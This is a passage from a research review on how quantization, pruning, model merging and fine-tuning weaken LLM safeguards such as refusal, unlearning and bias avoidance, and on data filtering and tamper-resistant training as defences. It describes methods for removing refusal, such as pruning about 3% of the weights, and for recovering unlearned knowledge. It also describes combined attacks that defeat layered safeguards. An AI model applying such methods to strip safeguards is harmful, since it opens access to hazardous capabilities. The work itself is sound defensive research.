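| Six shuffled or random errors, range | -2.5 to +2.7 | -7.3 to +6.5 |

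The shift grows steadily with the size of the real rounding error and appears to change sign when the error does, although neither reversed result is statistically significant by itself. Shuffled and random errors produced shifts that averaged close to zero. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift comes from the specific rounding error, not from a general tendency of either model to shift that way when its weights are disturbed.

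That conclusion is better supported for Qwen than for Llama. Kaya's uncertainty intervals reflect variation between prompts, but variation between random draws also matters. Llama's six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with about 2.8 for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled versions all lowered compliance, by 4.8 points on average, so part of the shift may come from how the errors are distributed rather than where each one falls, though six draws are too few to tell.

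The result is compatible with earlier work by Peng and colleagues (2024), who found, in Kaya's summary, that random changes to the weights leave a model's average safety intact within a "basin" around the original. Kaya's random changes also left average safety about where it was, but a firm deploys a single rounded copy, and a single random draw moved Llama by as much as 7 points. Safety can also stay the same on average across random directions while changing in particular ones, and rounding error moves the model in one of those.

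This also helps to explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ cut refusal by 22.7 points in Llama 3.2 3B. Kaya rounded the same model with another implementation of AWQ, and its compliance with jailbreaks rose by only 1.0 point, well within the margin of error. With GPTQ, Kadadekar found that refusal fell by 20.9 points, whereas Kaya found that compliance fell by 5.2 points. The prompts differed as well, so the comparison isn't exact, but two files with the same model name and format name can evidently behave differently. Neither study found much change with Q4_K_M. Kaya also cites an audit of 66 quantized models by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), in which no method was consistently the safest.

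The usual check of a rounding is whether the rounded copy still gives high probability to text the original model would write. This check would have missed Llama's shift, because the half-size error barely changed that measure even though compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

### Refusal that held and bias that may have risen

A rounded model can keep its refusals and still get worse in ways that refusal tests don't cover. Ferrara (2026) tested this in *QuantiBias* on larger and newer models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B, at precisions from full down to about one bit per weight. The software stores the more sensitive parts more precisely, so the "4-bit" version actually used 5.2 bits per weight and the "2-bit" version 2.8.

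Every rounded version refused about 98% of directly harmful requests. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound alarming stayed near 33%, and accuracy on BBQ's multiple-choice questions stayed near 97%. A firm that ran only these tests would conclude that even extreme rounding was safe.

Ferrara then asked the model open-ended questions in eight languages, giving it room to volunteer a stereotype. He also used CEB, a test of whether the model continues a text in a biased way. Two AI graders, a small Qwen model and a model from a different developer, scored the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers graded as biased.

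| Test and grader | "4-bit" version | "2-bit" version | "1-bit" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions, Qwen grader | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Open questions, independent grader | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| CEB, Qwen grader | 3.5 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| CEB, independent grader | 13.5 | 23.0 | 37.6 |

The paper's results support a weaker claim than its abstract, which calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization. On the open questions, the independent grader found a high level of bias that hardly changed with rounding, and Ferrara calls the rise on this test provisional. CEB gives better evidence, because both graders found more bias in the "2-bit" version than in the "4-bit" one. With about 960 answers per version, a rise from 13.5% to 23.0% is too large to be chance. The "1-bit" version is a separately built model, so its figures are weaker evidence about rounding.

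All of these comparisons start at the "4-bit" version, so they can show the effect of rounding further but not how much of the bias was there before any rounding. The study does establish that refusal and multiple-choice tests are poor indicators of how biased a model's written answers are.

Letting the model reason before it answered roughly halved the rate of stereotypes on Qwen, as scored by the Qwen grader, but made almost no difference on Gemma-4-31B.

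Multiple-choice tests can miss changes, and their total scores can hide changes in individual answers. Ferrara cites Rath and Maliakkal (2026), who found that 3-bit rounding turned 6% to 21% of previously unbiased BBQ answers into stereotypical ones, and Hua and colleagues (2026), who found that such flips often cancelled out in the total score. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed the same pattern for refusal.

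### Why some behaviours flip and others hold

Ferrara explains the contrast between refusal and bias with a simple model. The margin $m$ is how far the model's score for a safe next token exceeds its score for an unsafe one. Rounding shifts the margin by a random amount, with an average of zero and a typical size $s$. The choice flips if the shift is larger than the margin and in the wrong direction, which happens with probability

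$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

The same rounding would overturn a behaviour with probability 0.00003 if the behaviour's margin is four times the noise, and with probability 0.31 if the margin is half the noise. On this account, refusing an openly harmful request has a wide margin because developers train it directly. They rarely train a model directly not to volunteer a stereotype in a long answer, so that margin is narrow.

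The noise roughly doubles with each bit removed, so the change is abrupt. If a behaviour's margin is four times the noise at 4 bits, it is twice the noise at 3 bits, where the behaviour flips 2.3% of the time, and equal to the noise at 2 bits, where it flips 16% of the time. A margin of half the noise at 4 bits is eight times the noise at 8 bits, so the behaviour almost never flips. This fits the finding that overall rates hardly change in 8-bit copies.

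Ferrara presents this account as consistent with his results, but he did not test it by measuring the margins. Kaya cites a study by Razan and Shivam (2026) that examined the margins of the first token. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that broke, as the account predicts. But treating the rounding as random noise of the right size predicted fewer flips than real 4-bit rounding caused.

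Kaya's reversed errors point to what is missing. If the shifts were pure noise around zero, reversing every error would change the overall rate by about the same amount in the same direction, and so would random errors of equal size. Instead, the reversed errors moved both models the other way. A given set of rounding errors seems to push many prompts in a common direction. The formula can allow for this with a shared drift $d$ against the safeguard:

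$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m-d}{s}\right).$$

If the margin is half the noise, a drift as large as the margin raises the flip rate from 31% to 50% when it goes against the safeguard, and lowers it to 16% when it goes in the safeguard's favour. Two rounded copies with identical noise could then differ greatly in how often they refuse, which is roughly what the audits found. Kaya also cites Wu and colleagues (2026), who found across sixteen models that quantization shrinks margins instead of adding random noise. That would amount to a drift against whichever choice was more likely before rounding, safe or not.

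Before release, a developer could measure the margins on a set of harmful requests and see how many refusals are close enough to the boundary for rounding to matter. The drift is harder to predict because it depends on the particular copy, so finding it requires testing that copy.

### One rounding and several safeguards

Rounding to 4 bits defeats most unlearning because the training that installed it changed the weights so little, whereas its effect on refusal depends on the margins and the direction of the rounding errors. These different causes give no particular reason to expect a copy that has lost its unlearning to have lost its refusal too. The two studies that report more than one safeguard on the same rounded copies are by Zhang and colleagues and by Ferrara. In Zhang and colleagues' models, unlearning failed but truthfulness changed little. In Ferrara's models, refusal held, though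 the safeguard against bias may have failed.

Nobody seems to have rounded a chat model with both unlearning and refusal training and then measured both. With the common unlearning methods, a 4-bit copy will probably have recovered much of the removed knowledge. A developer that relies on unlearning as a second layer behind refusal would then have only refusal left, and in some copies refusal is likely to be weaker than in the model the developer tested.

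Rounding to 8 bits avoids most of these effects. It left unlearning nearly intact in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and none of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a statistically significant change in refusal after he corrected for the number of tests. An 8-bit file is about twice the size of a 4-bit one, so many people running models on a laptop will choose 4-bit.

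## Pruning weights and merging models

Rounding changes every weight slightly, but pruning removes only some weights, so its effect on a safeguard depends on which ones it removes. Merging can undo several stages of training at once.

### The weights that only refusal needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models, now long out of date, for weights that are necessary for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They estimated how much each weight contributed to refusing harmful requests and to answering ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals and low for ordinary answers.

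These weights made up about 3% of the total. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7B model.

The team found a similar result when it removed ranks. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of which detects one input pattern and produces one output pattern. The number of these components is the matrix's rank, though researchers also loosely call each component a rank. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was enough to break refusal. In one run, 71% of plain harmful requests got through, while accuracy on the ability tests stayed at 58%.

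Wei and colleagues counted a request as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. Souly and colleagues found that this method greatly overstates harm, so the modified models were probably less useful to an attacker than the percentages suggest.

The weights used for refusal also overlap heavily with those used for general ability. Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals, without sparing those needed for ordinary answers, cut accuracy to about 35%. To decline a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request and write a sentence, and it uses the same weights for that as for everything else. The 3% includes only the weights specific to refusing.

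### Why locking those weights doesn't protect refusal

If refusal depends on a few particular weights, freezing them during fine-tuning might protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights most important for refusal in the 7B model while fine-tuning it on harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse afterwards.

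| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped only against the smallest run. With 100 examples, the model lost nearly all its refusals even when two thirds of its weights couldn't change. (Qi and colleagues found a much smaller loss with the same model and dataset, but they counted only replies with the highest harmfulness grade.)

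Pruning these weights left the original model unable to refuse, but the freezing experiment showed that a model can keep them and still stop refusing. Both results make sense if a model refuses when its score for declining is higher than its score for complying. If declining scores 5 and complying scores 2, pruning the refusal weights might make the model comply by cutting the score for declining to 0. Fine-tuning can leave that score at 5 and still make the model comply by changing other weights to raise the score for complying to 6.

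Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism, though they didn't trace any. If so, refusal has no single location that a developer could lock, and a model could stop refusing even with its original refusal weights intact. This is consistent with Kadadekar's finding that some rounded copies stopped refusing while their refusal direction hardly changed.

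### What ordinary pruning does to bias

People who prune a model to shrink it aren't trying to remove refusal. A popular method called Wanda gives each weight an importance score,

$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $\lVert X_j \rVert$ is the overall size of the inputs it multiplies while the model reads some sample text. Wanda then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The sample is usually general web text, so a weight that matters only in rare situations gets a low score.

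For example, suppose a weight of 0.1 receives inputs of size 0.2 on web text and size 5 on harmful requests. It scores 0.02 on web text but would score 0.5 on harmful requests. A weight of 0.05 with inputs of size 1 on web text scores 0.05, so Wanda would delete the 0.1 weight first.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, offer this as an explanation for what happened to three chat models they pruned. They used BBQ questions whose passages don't contain enough information for an answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". Their stereotype score is the share of answers that pick the stereotyped option. A perfect model would score 0, and one guessing among the three options would score about 0.33. They compared this score with perplexity, a standard check on pruned models that measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better).

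| Model | Perplexity: original / 50% pruned / 70% pruned | Stereotype score: original / 50% pruned / 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.9 / 13.1 / 67.7 | 0.065 / 0.065 / 0.332 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4 / 4.5 / 7.1 | 0.282 / 0.519 / 0.405 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.4 / 5.7 / 19.4 | 0.149 / 0.144 / 0.381 |

Pruning 50% of Mistral's weights raised its perplexity by only 3.5%, which a firm would probably accept, but raised its stereotype score by 83.7%, to well above guessing. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the methods that best preserve fluency are the most dangerous, because they hide the damage. However, the evidence for this comes mostly from one model at one level of pruning, and the stereotype scores of Gemma and Phi hardly changed at 50%.

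At 70%, all three models were worse than their originals, but Gemma's score was almost exactly what guessing would give, and its perplexity had risen more than sevenfold. It had probably lost the ability to answer the questions rather than become prejudiced.

The same problem affects another of their results. They asked each question five times and found that, after 70% pruning, 47% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer drew at least one. If a model guessed independently each time, the figure would be $1 - (2/3)^5$, or 87%, and if it repeated the same guess five times, it would be 33%. The reported figures fall between these two, so guessing could produce the whole effect.

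*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), cited by Rath and Maliakkal, found that pruning can reduce openly toxic output while making stereotypes worse.

A firm may also take on the risk for no benefit. Rath and Maliakkal's pruned model files were as large as the originals because the software still stored every zero, and the models ran no faster on Apple's laptop chips.

### Several safeguards in the same pruned copies

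Rath and Maliakkal didn't test refusal, but von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) did in *UNICOMP*. They tested it alongside truthfulness, bias and privacy in the same compressed copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so their study directly tests for joint failure. They removed half of the weights with either Wanda or a similar method, SparseGPT. Each method could choose the weights freely or follow a 2:4 pattern, which removes two weights from every group of four. In their tests on Nvidia chips, only the 2:4 pattern made Llama much faster.

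All figures in the table are percentages. Higher is better except in the last column, which shows how often the model revealed private details from a collection of company emails.

| Model and change | MMLU | Misuse requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | Private details disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 61.4 | 87.0 | 50.9 | 79.2 | 11.0 |
| Wanda, free choice | 40.6 | 77.9 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 11.8 |
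| SparseGPT, free choice | 48.3 | 80.1 | 48.3 | 51.0 | 5.8 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6 | 59.5 | 1.7 | 37.3 | 1.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3 | 68.3 | 9.1 | 43.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, original | 71.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.1 | 3.5 |
| Wanda, free choice | 67.0 | 85.9 | 59.1 | 79.4 | 5.3 |
| SparseGPT, free choice | 66.7 | 81.9 | 54.0 | 81.3 | 3.8 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 54.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 | 49.5 | 6.0 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 55.6 | 79.4 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 3.5 |

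All eight pruned copies refused fewer misuse requests than their originals and scored lower on both TruthfulQA and BBQ. In that sense they are all joint failures, but they also lost general ability. The 2:4 copies of Llama scored close to chance on MMLU, and a TruthfulQA score of 1.7% suggests that the model no longer answered in a form the test could score. The four Llama copies rank in the same order whether sorted by lost refusals or by lost MMLU accuracy.

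The Qwen copies pruned by free choice are more informative because they still worked fairly well. Their MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 points, their refusal by 5 and 9 points, and their TruthfulQA accuracy by 11 and 16 points. Truthfulness fell further than you would expect from MMLU alone. But accuracy on hard mathematics problems dropped from 75.6% to about 43%, so MMLU understates the damage, and the safeguards may have declined along with everything else.

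Removing half of the weights, with no restriction on which ones, lowered refusal by 5 to 9 points, while removing a carefully chosen 3% in the earlier Llama 2 experiments eliminated nearly all of it. If pruning on web text tended to pick out the weights specific to refusal, you would expect a much larger loss. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it is a reason to doubt that Rath and Maliakkal's explanation for bias also applies to refusal.

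Some properties held steady or improved. Llama's TruthfulQA score barely changed after free-choice pruning with Wanda, although its MMLU accuracy fell by 21 points. Three of the four pruned Qwen copies did slightly better than the original on tests of checking claims about science, health and climate. The 2:4 copies of Llama disclosed far fewer private details, probably because they were too badly damaged to recall them. They also did much worse at recognising that a situation involved private information (one copy fell from 65% to 27%), so the lower disclosure rate is hardly a gain in privacy protection.

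von Rad and colleagues summarise each property in a single score and find that truthfulness falls in step with ability, while safety, fairness and privacy do not. The scores for safety and privacy need caution. The safety score includes a jailbreak test on which the automatic judge agreed with humans in only 61.5% of sampled cases. Of the 19 jailbreak scores in the paper, 13 also match, to the second decimal, figures that it lists for misuse refusal, often for a different model. This looks like a copying error. The privacy score adds disclosure rates to refusal rates as if both were good. The misuse column doesn't share these problems, and the judge agreed with humans on all 13 of the misuse replies they checked.

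Low-rank compression has had much less testing of this kind. The study includes one example, Low-Rank Clone, a 4-billion-weight model made by shrinking Qwen2.5-7B's matrices and then training the result to imitate the original. It kept its BBQ score (83.1%), but its refusal of misuse requests fell to 81.2%, its TruthfulQA accuracy fell to 49.7%, and it disclosed private details more often (8.0%). It did beat the original by 16 to 25 points on three tests of telling correct text from made-up text, though. These results are weak evidence about low-rank compression in general because they come from a single model that also had a lot of new training.

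Developers may be able to prune more safely by changing the sample text used to score weights. Von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama with SparseGPT, and it got 55.0% on school mathematics when the sample text was reasoning problems and 36.9% when it was web text. Wei and colleagues found that removing the weights least important for refusal slightly improved resistance to attacks. Including refusals in the sample text might therefore protect refusal, but von Rad and colleagues tested the idea only for reasoning. Developers would also need to check whether unlearned knowledge returns, since Che and colleagues found that pruning can bring it back.

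### Averaging a chat model with its base model

Pruning damages a safeguard through the particular weights it removes. Merging a chat model with its base model can weaken every safeguard that came from later training at once, because the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + k\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\text{aligned}}$ is the weights of the finished chat model, and the bracket contains everything that changed after pre-training. Setting $k = 1$ gives the chat model, and $k = 0$ gives the base model. If post-training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, a merge with $k = 0.5$ puts it at 0.52. The merge halves the changes that taught the model to refuse and to answer more carefully, along with any changes from unlearning. This is the simplest way for several safeguards to fail together, since they need nothing in common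 except being added after pre-training.

Halving a change to the weights needn't halve the behaviour, however. Suppose that a safeguard's margin changes in proportion to $k$, from $m_0$ in the base model to $m_1$ in the chat model. The safeguard then fails when $k$ drops below

$$k^* = \frac{-m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

If refusal has a margin of $-1$ in the base model and 3 in the chat model, it fails below $k = 0.25$. If unlearning has margins of $-3$ and 1, it fails below $k = 0.75$. A merge at $k = 0.5$ would lose the unlearning and keep refusal, and a merge at $k = 0.2$ would lose both. Real networks aren't this tidy, but the example shows why joint failure is certain near $k = 0$ and depends on the margins at other values of $k$.

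People have good reasons to make such merges. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that post-training makes models badly overconfident and that merging partly corrects this. For Gemma-3-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 0.53 in the chat model, 0.22 in a merge with $k = 0.4$ and 0.02 in the base model. The merge was also more accurate (44.3%) than the chat model (39.8%) or the base model (42.4%).

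They then checked the safety of merges from $k = 0.1$ to $k = 0.9$ with WMDP and ToxiGen, a test built from machine-written hate speech. The table gives some of the results in percent. A higher score means a safer model on ToxiGen and a less safe one on WMDP.

| $k$ | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
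| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The ToxiGen scores fell to about the base model's level, as the formula predicts. Post-training had left the chat models with about as much hazardous knowledge as their base models, so merging had no unlearning to reverse and WMDP scores stayed nearly flat. The sweep therefore tests only one late-trained safeguard and can't show whether two would fail together.

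The ToxiGen loss was also far from proportional to $k$. When $k$ fell from 1 to 0.9, Gemma lost 28 of the 43 points that separate its chat and base models, and Qwen lost all of its advantage over its base model. This could happen if the chat models chose their answers by narrow margins, since a small step back toward the base model would then flip many of them. But Gemma's score for following instructions hardly changed over the same step, from 77.1% to 76.2%. The sudden jump at the endpoint in both models could also come from a difference in how the team ran the chat models and the merged ones. Merges at $k = 0.95$ and $k = 0.99$ would help distinguish these explanations.

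Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and no merge is less safe than the base. Their figures don't fully support the second claim, since most of the Qwen merges scored slightly worse than the base model on both tests. Hu and colleagues also overlook that someone who merges a chat model to make it more accurate may still assume it has a chat model's safeguards. They suggest $k = 0.5$ as a simple default for accuracy and calibration, but at that setting Gemma had lost its entire ToxiGen gain. They do tell practitioners to test a merge thoroughly for safety before using it.

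Setting $k$ above 1 to exaggerate the effects of post-training doesn't look like a way to strengthen safeguards. The score for following instructions fell from 75.4% at $k = 1.1$ to 10.3% at $k = 2.0$.

### Merging several chat models

Merges shared online usually combine several fine-tuned models, and these can keep their safeguards. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same chat model, one adding a change $a$ and the other a change $b$. Averaging their models gives

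$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b).$$

The refusal training is part of $\theta_{\text{chat}}$, which both models share, so averaging doesn't shrink it. Only the later changes shrink.

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, fine-tuned chat models from six families on tasks such as coding and mathematics, then merged them. In all six families, the merged models gave no harmful answers to plain harmful requests. Prompts crafted to defeat refusal did work on them, and an earlier safety-aware merging method by Hammoud and colleagues lowered those prompts' success rate by only 2 to 4 points.

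According to Zhe and colleagues, that earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), showed that a misaligned model can pass its unsafe behaviour on to the merged model. This fits the formula, because if $b$ is a change that removed refusal, half of it survives the averaging. Whether half is enough to remove refusal depends on the margin. The safety of a merge therefore depends on every model in it, and a user who downloads a merge of five models may not know how their makers trained them.

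Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhe and colleagues merged a model that had undergone unlearning. The formulas suggest that the result would depend on the other models in the merge. Suppose a developer applies unlearning to a chat model, and a user averages it with an ordinary fine-tuned copy of the chat model from before the unlearning. Both models share the refusal training, so the merged model keeps all of the weight change from that training but only half of the change from unlearning. If the user averages the unlearned model with the base model instead, the merge halves both changes.

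Halving the edit to the weights may reverse much of the unlearning, because methods such as RMU alter them only slightly and leave most of the knowledge in place. But the knowledge could stay hidden if the scrambling of activations still worked at half strength. Running WMDP and StrongREJECT on both kinds of merge, at several values of $k$, would show which safeguard fails first.

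## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers add refusal, unlearning and careful answering to a model after pre-training. Fine-tuning the model, rounding its weights or merging it with another model can undo much of this later training. This could be because anything stored in weights is easy to remove, or because only late additions are. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by pre-training models from scratch on text without the dangerous material, then trying to add the knowledge by fine-tuning.

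### How the filter worked

The team wanted to filter out the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. A pre-training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts to read, so the team used an automated search with two stages.

The first stage was a keyword check. A language model processed 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After some were removed, 6,178 terms remained. The check flagged any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pre-training documents. On labelled test sets it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 42% to 56% of what it flagged was harmless. The second stage was a small classifier that read the flagged documents and kept those it labelled as harmless. Both stages together added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

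Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific text and instructions. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, which cut the share of documents removed there from about 9% to 5%.

### What the filtered models knew

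The team first had to deal with a flaw in WMDP, whose answers can often be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, and three larger models scored 50% to 55% without seeing the questions. Some of the apparent recovery of knowledge in earlier unlearning studies may therefore have been a regained ability to guess, though that is unlikely to explain scores well above 60%.

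O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter tests. One dropped the 405 questions whose answers all three larger models had guessed, leaving 868. The other hid the options and measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The last column of the table shows the average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | Stricter multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU | General ability |
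|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden. On multiple choice they still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

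These models were weak, however. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also had no chat training, so they had not been trained to refuse requests. The experiment can't show how filtering interacts with refusal or truthfulness.

### Putting the knowledge back

To restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the papers that accompany WMDP, including those used to write its questions. Probably no public data would be more useful for this. The runs went up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas the attacks by Che and colleagues on unlearned models had needed a few dozen steps at most. The filtered models were still resistant after this training, and the team estimates that filtering outperformed the best safeguards added after pre-training by more than a factor of ten.

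Another test trained the models for just as long on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve. Circuit-breaking, which Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting, scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. It quickly stopped working under the same training.

Unlearning is easier to reverse than filtering because an unlearned model still contains most of the knowledge. Suppose a topic consists of 1,000 unrelated facts. The weights of an unlearned model encode most of them, along with a change that blocks access. Training on ten examples about some other subject may be enough to undo that change and restore access to all the facts the model still encodes. A filtered model must learn each fact from text that states it, so ten documents with one fact each restore at most 1% of the topic, and Wikipedia articles on other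 subjects restore none of it.

The same reasoning should apply to the routine changes too. Rounding can return an unlearned model to something close to its earlier weights, but a filtered model has no earlier version that knew the material. Merging a chat model with its base model shrinks everything that post-training added, but a filtered model lacks the knowledge in $\theta_{\text{base}}$ itself, whatever the value of $k$. These are predictions, because O'Brien and colleagues didn't round, prune or merge their models.

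It is debatable how much protection 10,000 steps represents. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 305 million tokens, only 0.06% of the number used in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think getting good data is the bigger obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

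Besides leaving out dangerous knowledge, researchers tried teaching the models false biology by mixing false documents into the last phase of training. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### What filtering does not cover

A filtered model can still use information that the user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer by reading the abstract of the relevant paper, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. The harm from this failure is limited, because a person who has the abstract could read it too. The failure would matter more for a model that can search the web and piece together many difficult documents, which is a harder task than the one tested.

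Filtering has also worked poorly when the aim was to prevent bad behaviour rather than to remove dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues cite two teams that removed toxic and harmful text from pre-training data and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to attack with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered and an unfiltered model from one of these teams, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

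They suggest that a precise fact comes from a small share of the training documents, so a filter can catch nearly all its sources. A tendency, such as toxicity or willingness to attempt any request, needs no precise information and can emerge from many kinds of text. They did not test deception. It seems to be a tendency too, because asserting something false takes no rare knowledge, so I would not expect filtering to protect honesty.

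### Filtering and circuit-breaking in the same model

Circuit-breaking and filtering fail for different reasons, because filtering keeps facts out of the weights while circuit-breaking interferes with the processing of a topic, wherever the facts come from. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit-breaking to filtered and unfiltered models and ran the same attacks on all of them. Their study is one of the few direct tests of whether two safeguards fail independently.

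| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 16 example questions and answers | Partly held | Held | Held |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Held | Failed early | Held |
| Answer included in the prompt | Failed | Held | Held |
| Fine-tuning, then answer included in the prompt | Failed | Failed | Failed |

In the second and third rows, each safeguard covers for the other. Suppose an attacker picks one of those two attacks at random. Each safeguard then fails with probability 0.5, but they never fail together, so the correlation between their failures is $-1$. The formula for two layers gives

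$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.5^2 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.$$

That is better than the 0.25 that independence would give. But an attacker can also fine-tune the model to remove the circuit-breaking and then put information in the prompt for the model to use. Nothing the team tested withstood this combination.

Even then the attacker hasn't undone the filtering, since the model still has to get the facts from the prompt. Both layers also restrict access to hazardous knowledge. The result is good evidence that two safeguards in one set of weights can have separate weaknesses, but it doesn't show this for refusal and truthfulness.

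### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Filtering is no use for a model that already exists, so researchers have also tried to harden late-added safeguards. The best-known attempt is TAR, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It first adds an ordinary safeguard, then repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack and adjusts the starting weights so that the attack goes badly:

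$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\!\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_2 \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{resist}}$ is low if that model is still safe. The second term preserves general ability, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. When the team defined "safe" as predicting hazardous text badly, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker then recovered. Training the model to stay as uncertain as possible about the text worked better.

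The table shows the accuracy of versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP, in percent, before tampering and on average after up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning.

| Safeguard | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 / 70.5 | 47.8 / 47.8 | 46.4 / 46.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 / 64.9 | 27.5 / 46.0 | 29.5 / 42.2 |
| TAR | 28.1 / 35.2 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 23.6 / 28.6 |

On these averages, TAR nearly solved the problem, but it lowered accuracy on the rest of MMLU by 10.6 points. It did much less for refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% against the ordinary chat model, and TAR cut the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The refusal version had 100 rounds of hardening, compared with 750 for the knowledge versions, which may partly explain the weaker result for refusal. These were separate copies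 of the model, so none had both safeguards hardened.

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the evaluation of the biology version in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in December 2024). Using the original code, they ran three of the published attacks five times each with different random seeds. The published figures fell within the range of results, but the best run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's. An attacker needs only one successful run, so an average over many runs and attacks is the wrong measure of security.

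Apparently, TAR also still disrupted the early steps of attacks. Qi and colleagues found that the attacks TAR resisted went wrong in their first few updates, when the gradients became enormous. An attack with a more stable start consistently recovered most of the knowledge.

They also fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless biology text that the method was supposed to leave alone, and most of the lost accuracy came back. RepNoise, another hardened safeguard, failed the same way after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models passed a similar test with Wikipedia text, which is the clearest contrast between hardening a model and filtering its training data.

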